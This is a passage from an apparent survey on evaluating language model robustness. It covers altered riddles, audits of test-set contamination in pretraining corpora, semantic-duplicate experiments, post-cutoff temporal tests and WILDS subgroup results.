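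A model trained to reason may still fail to apply an unfamiliar rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning. The one with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary test problems and 41.2% on problems with rules that contradicted familiar facts. The one with 3 billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Both models are small, so the result may not carry over to leading systems.

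### Puzzles without the trick

Some newer tests make a familiar problem easier. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removes the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

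Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the errors on the altered riddles. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

Memorisation seems to explain part of the models' pattern. To measure it, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But asking how an ordinary event is possible also implies that something about it is odd, so looking for a trick is not unreasonable.

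The models answered with their reasoning modes switched off, so these scores don't show the best they could do. Results also differed widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading on most of the altered riddles, while each of the others answered more than a third of them as if they contained a trick.

Reasoning can make this kind of error worse. The Fibonacci puzzle is to work out how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits would not change. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual growth pattern.

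The problem exists, but its size is harder to judge. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven models solved 25 famous logic puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions. For another set of altered puzzles, in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the old answer and to try again if they did not. As with ANLI, a test built this way exaggerates how often models fail on altered problems in general.

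A company might give a model an unusual labelling rule, such as counting complaints phrased as jokes as positive. It can test for the same error by checking the model on tweets where this rule and the ordinary one give different labels. High accuracy on the other tweets would not show that the model had followed the instruction.

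## Searching pretraining data for the test sets

When a developer has published a model's pretraining data, researchers can search it for test items. Some also add or remove text before training to see how much the scores change. The results matter for almost every comparison across domains, because researchers rarely consider the pretraining data when they choose test sets.

Small fine-tuned models are affected too. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists about 90% of RoBERTa's pretraining data as web text, whereas BERT's had none. RoBERTa may have lost less than BERT on film reviews partly because it had already trained on many reviews. Most of the fine-tuned scores in BOSS come from T5, which Google pretrained on C4, a filtered copy of the web from April 2019.

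### Four kinds of exposure

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on product reviews and tests it on IMDb film reviews. Earlier training could have exposed the model to the test data in four ways:

- The data contain a test review with its answer. IMDb shows the reviewer's star rating next to each review, and the dataset's labels come from those ratings, so a copy of the web page may include both.
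- The data contain the text of a test review without its rating, for instance because a blog quoted it.
- The data contain other film reviews, from IMDb or elsewhere, but not the ones in the test set.
- After pretraining, the developer trained the model on labelled data for the same task, such as IMDb's own training set.

Pretraining data are contaminated only if they contain the test review itself, with or without its rating. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, consider a test set unsuitable for evaluating a model if the pretraining data include the answers. But Krishna and colleagues found that pretraining on a task's own sentences, even without labels, raised accuracy considerably.

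AdversarialQA, one of the question-answering sets in BOSS, takes its passages from SQuAD, so most pretraining corpora contain them, but its questions are new. Some developers have also used its labelled training set.

T0, an instruction-trained model, is an example. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) lists all three parts of AdversarialQA among its training data, along with reviews from IMDb, Amazon, Yelp and the film site Rotten Tomatoes. The developers left out NLI so they could test it as a new task. Yuan and colleagues later tested the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 on BOSS, which counts AdversarialQA and SST as out-of-domain. SST's sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes. The table compares T0 with T5-3B, a model of the same size and family without T0's instruction training, with no solved examples in either model's prompt.

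| BOSS test set | Related labelled data in T0's training | T5-3B | T0-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Reviews from the same site | 37.7 | 58.8 |
| DynaSent | Yelp reviews, which are very similar | 33.6 | 43.8 |
| SemEval tweets | No tweets | 34.3 | 41.1 |
| AdversarialQA | Its own training set | 18.9 | 41.9 |
| NewsQA | Other question-answering sets | 21.4 | 54.2 |
| SearchQA | Other question-answering sets | 13.4 | 39.6 |

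In sentiment analysis, T0's advantage was largest on SST, where it had trained on reviews from the same site. Exposure may explain this, but SST was also the easiest of the three sets for the small fine-tuned model. In question answering, T0 gained less on AdversarialQA than on NewsQA or SearchQA, even though it had trained on AdversarialQA's training set. It seems to have learned mostly how to answer questions about a passage in general. A model can therefore have trained on a test set's domain, which makes the label "out-of-domain" wrong, and still not score unusually high on it.

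### What audits of open corpora find

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the test sets of GLUE and several other benchmarks. They counted a sentence as a match if it occurred in C4 word for word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The match rate was 11.0% for SST-2's test sentences, 15.2% for MultiNLI's premises and 14.2% for its hypotheses. The highest rate was 53.6%, for the Wikipedia sentences in QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Only 1.8% of QNLI's questions matched. Dodge and colleagues found no labelled copies that had entered C4 through a dataset posted online.

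In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched C4 and three other corpora for 82 test sets. They used a stricter rule, counting an item as found only if all its parts, such as the premise and the hypothesis, occurred in the same document. The parts could be in any order and far apart, and the search ignored the answers. The table shows the percentage of each test set that they found.

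| Test set | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 1.65 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| SNLI | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| SICK (NLI and similarity) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 4.79 | 52.61 |
| RTE (NLI) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 67.47 |
| PAWS | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Amazon reviews, multilingual collection | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 2.06 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
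| SQuAD-style questions on the New York Times | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD-style questions on Amazon reviews | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rate stayed below 5% in every corpus for 67 of the 82 test sets. The exceptions depend heavily on the corpus. A model pretrained on C4 would have seen almost none of SICK, which GLUE-X uses as an out-of-domain test, but one pretrained on RedPajama would have seen about half of it. A copy of the dataset in a code repository could explain the difference.

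The measured overlap also depends on whether sentences are matched separately or in pairs. About 15% of MultiNLI's premises and 14% of its hypotheses occur somewhere in C4, but only 1.65% of the pairs occur in one document. Many of the single matches may be short, common sentences. Counting pairs is better for NLI because the label depends on how the two sentences are related. T0's developers also searched for ANLI's premises and hypotheses separately. They found matches for 337 of 1,000 premises, which mostly come from the internet, but for only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses, and concluded that T0 could not have solved ANLI from memory.

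Sentiment datasets are harder to audit. Elazar and colleagues excluded tasks with a single input because a review can appear on the web without coming from the dataset. They therefore report no contamination rate for IMDb, although Dodge and colleagues name it as an example of a dataset built from web text.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large corpora, found that test items also reach the web through blogs and papers that quote them as examples, and through online quizzes and newer benchmarks that reuse them. Overlap can therefore grow after a benchmark's release. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared data from 2017–2020 with data from 2020–2023. Overlap rose by 8.3 percentage points for HellaSwag, whose items come from the internet, but by only 0.2 points for Winogrande, whose items people wrote from scratch.

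### Most developers do not report overlap

These audits cover corpora that anyone can download. For most commercial models, only the developer can search the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found enough information about overlap for only nine. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their method and results. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not qualify because its report gave too little detail about the method. The survey does not cover the leading models of 2026.

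Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether OPT and OLMo 2 had trained on the NLI datasets in their study. OLMo 2's training data are public, but searching such a large collection was harder than they had expected. They instead used two methods to look for signs of memorisation in a model's outputs. The results were mostly inconclusive but showed no sign of outright memorisation.

### Why paraphrases escape the search

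Many audits look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. GPT-3's developers used runs of up to 13 words. Suppose a test set includes the review "The film wastes a good cast on a plot that a child could have guessed in ten minutes." This 18-word sentence contains six overlapping runs of 13 words. The word "plot" is in all six, so a copy with "story" in its place shares no 13-word run with the original. A search for 13-word runs would miss this copy, and it would miss translations and summaries for the same reason.

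Searching for shorter runs of matching text finds more altered copies but also more coincidental matches. Zhang and colleagues give examples of matches on stock exam wording, quotations from news articles and long product names. A single overlap rate can include both these harmless matches and leaked questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for matches in meaning instead. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data for the open model Olmo 3 and all the data from its later training stages. For each test item, they found the training texts closest in meaning, then used a language model to judge whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test item. If so, they called the training item a semantic duplicate.

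They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the harder programming problems in CodeForces. The usual filters removed few of these duplicates. For CodeForces, the best single filter removed 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%.

These rates partly reflect a broad definition of a duplicate, which includes any training item that poses a more general problem containing the test problem. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such functions. It is debatable whether a model that has learned this technique has seen the test or has just learned to program. The study also found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and it did not search for sentiment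 or NLI datasets, so we can infer little from its rates about how many film reviews or premise–hypothesis pairs have close paraphrases in web data.

### Do test items in the training data raise scores?

Overlap does not always raise scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates how much of each benchmark overlaps with Llama 3's pretraining data and how much that raised the model's score. The estimated gains were high for HellaSwag and PiQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. For Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, an estimated 52% of the items overlapped, but this had almost no effect on the score. SQuAD also had high overlap under a loose criterion, but no gain.

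The kind of exposure may explain the difference. HellaSwag asks which sentence continues a text, so the original web page contains both the item and its answer. SQuAD's passages are on the web, but the model gets the passage during the test anyway, and people wrote the questions separately. These estimates only compare items with and without overlap, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

Researchers can measure the effect more directly by planting test items in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) did this with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, by pretraining models of several sizes on data with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. The copies raised scores on the original problems. But rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought scores back down to the level of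 uncontaminated models, because the models had memorised the solutions without getting better at mathematics.

Contamination during fine-tuning can raise scores with far fewer copies of the test data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 clean examples and another on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average still, 61.2%.

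### When near-duplicates help with other items

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on duplicates of some test items also improves performance on the rest of the benchmark. They split MuSR in half, made exact or altered copies of one half, and had a stronger model write step-by-step answers for them. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on these answers and tested it on both halves. They used TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, as a control.

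| Fine-tuning data | MuSR items with a duplicate in training | Other MuSR items | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, best of three kinds | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |

The model improved as much on the MuSR items without duplicates as on those with them, so it had not just memorised answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain did not extend to the control. Half of the benchmark had in effect served as in-domain training data for the other half. A score on a supposedly unfamiliar benchmark could rise in the same way if the training data contained enough close imitations of it.

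The control is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored near chance (about 24%) on TrueDetective. Results also differed on the other benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy. With MBPP, the benefit did extend to HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, which looks like ordinary learning. Accuracy there rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

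In a further experiment, 500 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples were semantic duplicates of MuSR items. For three models, including Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the other MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. Each duplicated item had four duplicates per 10,000 examples. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a natural rate, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, and they found no duplicates of MuSR items in the data they searched. For most text benchmarks, the gain from accidental duplicates is probably smaller.

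The results of the two planting experiments appear to conflict. Memorised MATH solutions did not help with reworded problems, but MuSR duplicates helped with entirely different items. The training stage and the format may explain the difference. The MATH experiment added verbatim copies to pretraining, whereas the MuSR experiment fine-tuned an already capable model on detailed solutions to problems with a common structure.

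*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) proposes a method for selecting pretraining text and tests whether contamination explains its benefit. The study removed every text that shared a 13-word run with the benchmarks, about 0.13% of the 630 million texts in the collection, and retrained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. The method still beat random selection, so verbatim overlap was not the cause. The paper also concludes that the model cannot have memorised the test items, but this does not follow, because the search would have missed paraphrases.

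### Removing a whole domain

A model can also benefit from pretraining on other text in the test set's domain, even if it has seen no test items. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine kinds of text, such as Wikipedia, books and biomedical papers. They pretrained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on all nine kinds and nine others, each with a different kind left out. They fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table shows some of the score changes relative to the model pretrained on all nine kinds.

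| Removed from pretraining (share of the data) | Wikipedia questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (2%) | −1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed (15%) | −0.3 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Other academic text (13%) | −0.3 | −0.9 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Books (7%) | −3.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| Common Crawl, a general web crawl (27%) | −3.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |

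Removing PubMed had the clearest specific effect, lowering scores on biomedical questions by 5.8, far more than on most other groups. Pretraining on a domain can therefore make a model better at a task in that domain, even if all the labelled examples come from elsewhere. Yet removing the general web crawl lowered biomedical scores almost as much, and removing academic text did not hurt performance on academic questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books already cover many academic topics.

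These results are hard to interpret as tests of unfamiliar domains because taking out Wikipedia does not remove the many web pages that quote or paraphrase it, and fine-tuning on Natural Questions brings Wikipedia passages back in. The removed parts also differed in size, so some of the performance losses may come from pretraining on less text. Each condition had only one pretraining run, which makes small differences unreliable.

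Work on image models has gone further. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled those in several OOD test sets and retrained CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web images. Its performance remained fairly high, so near-copies of the test images could not explain most of its robustness. In 2024, they removed whole styles. For example, they trained only on natural photographs and tested on drawings and other renditions. Performance fell substantially, which suggests that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen those styles. Longpre and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for text, but they removed documents by source, not by genre. A direct equivalent would be to remove film reviews from every source in the pretraining data and then test the model on IMDb.

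### Are the benchmarks still out of domain?

On one view, many of these benchmarks no longer measure generalization. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that nobody has yet evaluated a large language model with a strict, verified separation between training and test data. Without that separation, a high score could reflect leaked answers, training text that closely resembles the test, or a skill that extends to unfamiliar text. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge much the same limitation in BOSS. The audits make leaked answers an unlikely explanation for most of the NLI and question-answering results from models pretrained on C4, but they do not rule out that related text in the pretraining data helped.

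The opposing view is that broad coverage is a legitimate way to make a model robust. Longpre and colleagues recommend including as many sources as possible, even some that seem irrelevant to the intended use. Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "contamination" because they don't regard all overlap as bad. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that bringing common tasks into the training distribution may be enough in practice, but they argue that developers who do this should say so openly, and that skilful interpolation between familiar examples may still not be equivalent to generalization.

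A leaked answer is a problem on either view. The disagreement is about other text from the domain and labelled data for the same task. If T0 does well on SST after training on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, that is a reason to use it for film reviews, but weak evidence about how it would handle court filings.

A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would pretrain one model with film reviews and another with an equal amount of other text in their place. They would fine-tune both on product reviews, then test them on the public IMDb reviews and on new film reviews that neither model could have seen. If the model pretrained with film reviews did better on the public reviews than on equally difficult new ones, it would probably have memorised some of them. If it did equally well on both but the other model did much worse, its success would depend on having seen film reviews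 in pretraining. If both models did equally well on the new reviews, the skill would have transferred from other kinds of text.

Few groups have the compute to pretrain large models twice for one test, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a check that takes less compute, which is to report a second benchmark from the same domain, one where the model scores well above chance. If a new model improves on the well-known benchmark but not on the second, the gain is probably specific to that benchmark. This check cannot distinguish coverage of the domain from transfer, since either would raise both scores.

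## Tests on text written after the training data ends

When researchers cannot search a model's pretraining data, they can test the model on text written after its cutoff, the date on which its training data end. Comparing its scores on items from before and after the cutoff provides a natural experiment. If the model does much worse on the later items, its scores on the earlier ones may be partly due to text it saw in training.

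Other differences between old and new items can produce the same result. The later texts may be harder for every model. They may also concern new facts, so that a low score reflects missing knowledge rather than an inability to do the task. Conversely, a new item may repeat what older text already says. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which uses 1,713 dated news questions to find where a model's knowledge ends, includes the question "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?", which a model can answer from older text because the date never changes. According to *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), some old items have outdated reference answers, so a model loses points for giving the current answer. This lowers scores on items from before the cutoff and can hide a fall after it.

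### Predicting later text

To control for the difficulty of the test articles, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One model's data ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both models on the same unseen articles from those two years. The table shows each model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better.

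| Test text, 2018–2019 | Up-to-date model | Outdated model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened over the two years in all three collections. On news, a 60% larger model trained on outdated data got worse just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller model trained on up-to-date data did better.

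Much of the difficulty came from new words and names. The outdated model's perplexity on the smaller news collection was 22 for all words, but about 110 for 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok". Perplexity on these words was 695 at their first occurrence in an article and 76 at their second, if the first was still in the model's context. A model can therefore pick up some new vocabulary from its context.

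Recent studies train models on dated snapshots of the web. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of three web collections. They calculated the excess loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t:

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

This is a target drop measured in loss. Excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was larger when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than the other way round. Some of the shift in the data may reflect how the web was sampled, because Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, expanded its coverage in 2017.

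Some kinds of text change faster than others. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models month by month on 114 web snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. From each model's loss they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the whole period, again to control for difficulty. On general web text, the difference for one model with 3 billion weights averaged −0.01 for the month it had just trained on and 0.15 for future months. The difference rose from 0.00 to 0.10 on news and from 0.02 to 0.06 on Wikipedia. New test sets built from Wikipedia may therefore understate how quickly other text changes.

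### Ageing and missed improvement

Higher loss on later text does not necessarily mean lower accuracy on a task. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled data from different periods and tested each version on the same later or earlier data. They calculated

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t)

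where S(t′→t) is the score after training on period t′ and testing on period t. The last factor reverses the sign for training data older than the test data, so losses in both directions lie on one rising line. The slope of this line is the number of points lost per period of separation. The table shows seven of the eight tasks, scored by F1 except for summaries, whose score measures overlap with a reference summary.

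| Task | Points lost per period |
|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summarising news | 1.38 |
| Main angle of a news article | 0.98 |
| Type of a named entity in a tweet | 0.96 |
| Type of a scientific term | 0.67 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether a period means one year or the two-year blocks it used for news, so the slopes give only a rough ranking, but the difference between party affiliation and star ratings is very large. A classifier trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 had an F1 of 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. One trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the 2020 set, so the target drop was about 30 points, compared with a source drop of 43. The balance of labels also changed, from more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic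 one in 2015 to the reverse by 2020.

Newer unlabelled text helped little. When Luu and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on tweets from 2020 and then fine-tuned it on labels from 2015, its F1 on 2020 tweets rose only from 48.4 to 50.8, so a developer would need new labels for this task.

A model can also keep its accuracy yet do worse than a newer model could. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) distinguish deterioration, a fall in an existing model's score, from adaptation, the gain from retraining on more recent labels. The table shows F1 scores.

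| Task and model | Old model, first later period | Old model, last period | Retrained model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Subject area of New York Times articles, RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| Names in tweets, RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Names in tweets, LSTM with GloVe vectors | 55.2 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| Names in tweets, LSTM with random vectors | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |

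The sentiment classifier, trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003, scored 4 points higher on reviews from 2016 to 2018 than on those from 2004 to 2006, but retraining would have added another 5 points. Calderon and colleagues call this the unobserved scenario, in which a model's score rises on the new domain despite a target drop, meaning that it still scores lower than a model trained on that domain. The news classifier's score fell by 6 points. When RoBERTa was tested on recognizing names in tweets, its score jumped on tweets from 2019 whichever year it had trained on, so that year's tweets were probably easier.

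Pretraining appears to slow a model's decline on newer text, since the LSTM with random vectors lost more than half its score and the one with GloVe vectors lost only a point. RoBERTa's results are weaker evidence about text written after a training cutoff, because its pretraining data overlapped in time with all the test periods. But two sets of pretrained vectors that predate the Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018 showed no average deterioration on those reviews either.

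*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) gives a similar ranking of tasks for social media. On tweets from after the training period, scores were lower by an average of 4.5 points for hate speech, 2.4 for finding names and 0.8 for topics, while sentiment scores rose by 0.1. The likely reason is that sentiment is usually clear from the surrounding words, whereas names and events change. The hate speech dataset also depends on events, because its makers found the tweets by searching for particular events.

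The evidence that performance drops only slightly on newer text is thus most consistent for sentiment classification. Performance drops much more on tasks that depend on who is in the news. A company's classifier for praise and criticism should therefore get worse slowly, though it may still benefit from newer labels.

### Questions about recent events

Performance falls most when a model has to recall facts from after its cutoff. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower when the pretraining data ended longer before that year. In a reading test on news articles from 2009, by contrast, a model whose data ended in 2008 and one whose data ended in 2009 both had an F1 of 0.47, though this compares cutoffs only one year apart. The models did not need to know the answers already because the passages contained them.

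*NeoQA* (2025) extends a collection of weekly news quizzes to September 2024, nine months past the reported cutoff of GPT-4 Turbo. Without supporting articles, every model tested performed worse over time. The paper attributes this mainly to missing knowledge but notes that the questions may also have changed. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) used questions about recent news events and found that accuracy was highest when the prompt included the full article.

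*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent benchmark of this kind, adds questions about financial facts every month. Its first 9,000 questions, each with four options, cover January 2023 to September 2026. The paper fits a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to each model's monthly accuracy. To control for difficulty, it also tests four older Qwen2.5 models, which stayed near the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy fell significantly more for the five newer models in this comparison than for these controls.

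They also tested recall and forecasting on the same company earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, recalled 87.3% of earnings published before its knowledge began to decline and 31.3% of those published after the decline levelled off. This drop was 46.7 percentage points larger than the drop for an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, on the same questions.

For the forecasts, the models received only financial data and company statements from before the quarter in question. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error roughly doubled in the later period, but the older model's error rose by about as much, so the increase evidently occurred because the later quarters were harder to forecast rather than because the model was less skilled on unfamiliar data. None of the four models tested had a significant change in forecast error relative to the older model.

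### A sudden fall or a gradual decline

In this invented example, one model's training data end in December 2025 and an older model's end in 2023. Both models answer the same questions, and the older one serves as a control. The table shows three possible results, as the percentage of questions each model answers correctly.

| Result | Model | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
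|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | Newer | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| | Older | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Harder questions | Newer | 80 | 77 | 74 | 71 |
| | Older | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Fading coverage | Newer | 80 | 76 | 72 | 68 |
| | Older | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Researchers can control for changes in difficulty by subtracting the older model's change in score across the cutoff from the newer model's. For the sudden fall, this gives −10 − 0 = −10 points, so training on text from before the cutoff seems to have raised the newer model's score by about 10 points. The calculation does not show whether the model had memorised the questions or learned the facts needed to answer them.

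With the harder questions, the newer model's average falls by 6 points, from 78.5 to 72.5, and the older model's also falls by 6. The difference between the two drops is 0, although comparing only the newer model's scores before and after the cutoff would have suggested contamination.

In the last case, the net change is −8 points, but there is no distinct change at the cutoff. This could happen because people keep writing about events for years, so the training data contain less about recent months than about earlier ones. In the *TiC-LM* experiments, performance on Wikipedia text from a given month often peaked only after the model had trained on snapshots from years later.

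Real declines in performance are often gradual. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly linearly with the guideline's year, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. In the financial benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025 and leveled off in June 2026, its developer's stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol also leveled off in June, four months after its official cutoff, so a developer's stated date may be a poor way to separate text from before and after the training data ends.

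Scores can also change steadily with the date of the text, even when all of it predates the training cutoff. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on news questions from 2007 to 2020 and on scientific papers from 2012 to 2025, all from before its official cutoff in February 2026. As the material became more recent, the model's scores rose on the news questions and fell on predicting which papers a passage cites.

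### The same sources, different questions

Whether scores fall after the cutoff can depend on how researchers write the questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reasoning problems based on mathematics and physics papers from before and after the cutoffs of eight models. Average accuracy was 2.2 points higher on problems from the later papers. When the researchers instead asked models to fill in words removed from the papers' abstracts, accuracy was mostly lower for later papers. The drop was 0.7 to 2.3 points for the three models they tested on their own collection.

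Rewording had a similar effect on multiple-choice questions about current events. With the reworded questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell 5.0 points after the cutoff instead of 7.6, and GPT-4's rose 2.8 points instead of falling 1.0. The answers and options stayed the same, so the original wording may have helped the models recognise text they had read.

However, a model's performance may not fall at its training cutoff even if the sources of the questions were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the gap-filling questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning problems.

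### Keeping tests up to date

A test set written after one model's cutoff may be in the training data of the next, so developers need new test items for each generation. Scores on recent items also better predict how a model will do in the near future. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated items and used earlier scores to predict later ones. The average prediction error was about a third lower when they used only the most recent year's score than when they averaged all previous years.

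Recent labeled examples can also be more useful for training than older ones. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the latest year's examples instead of the same number from all earlier years raised accuracy on the following year's examples by an average of 2.6 points.

Most refreshed benchmarks test knowledge of new facts, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can apply a familiar skill to new text. The NLI items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis based on recent Wikipedia text come closer to testing this. Models had high accuracy on the items without the usual cues, which suggests that new text alone need not cause large losses, although the items were fairly easy. A company could run a similar test by labelling a few hundred tweets from after the model's cutoff and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy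 on equally difficult older tweets.

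## Evidence from hospitals, platforms and other working settings

In daily use, a classifier often receives text that differs from its training data in date, user and institution at the same time. Studies of working systems can rarely separate the effects of these changes, which benchmark studies try to do, but they measure shifts that users face in practice.

### Averages that hide poor results

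*WILDS* includes two text datasets in which average accuracy hides a weakness. In one, DistilBERT classifies comments on online articles as toxic or non-toxic. *WILDS* also reports accuracy separately for the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Average accuracy over all comments was 92.2%, but the lowest of these separate scores was 56.0%.

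A likely reason is that the model learns a shortcut. If many training comments that mention a group are toxic, the model may treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments. Giving more weight during training to the group the model handled worst raised the lowest score to 70.0%. Recent methods have improved on this only slightly. *UNMASK* (2026) reports about 72% for both BERT and RoBERTa after retraining only the output layer, but this method did not help on NLI.

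In the other dataset, DistilBERT predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews by people whose reviews were not in the training data. Its average accuracy was 71.9%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%. The gap was similar for reviewers who were in the training data, so it is not caused by reviewers being new to the model. Some people may give ratings that are hard to predict from what they write.

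Chance also contributes to this gap. If the model were equally accurate for everyone and each person had 75 test reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile would still be about 65%.

The researchers chose datasets for *WILDS* that showed large drops in performance. Many other shifts they tried on Amazon and Yelp reviews, between product categories, users or years, caused only modest losses. The two datasets therefore show that average performance can hide large failures, but not how often this happens.

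### Predicting readmission in New York

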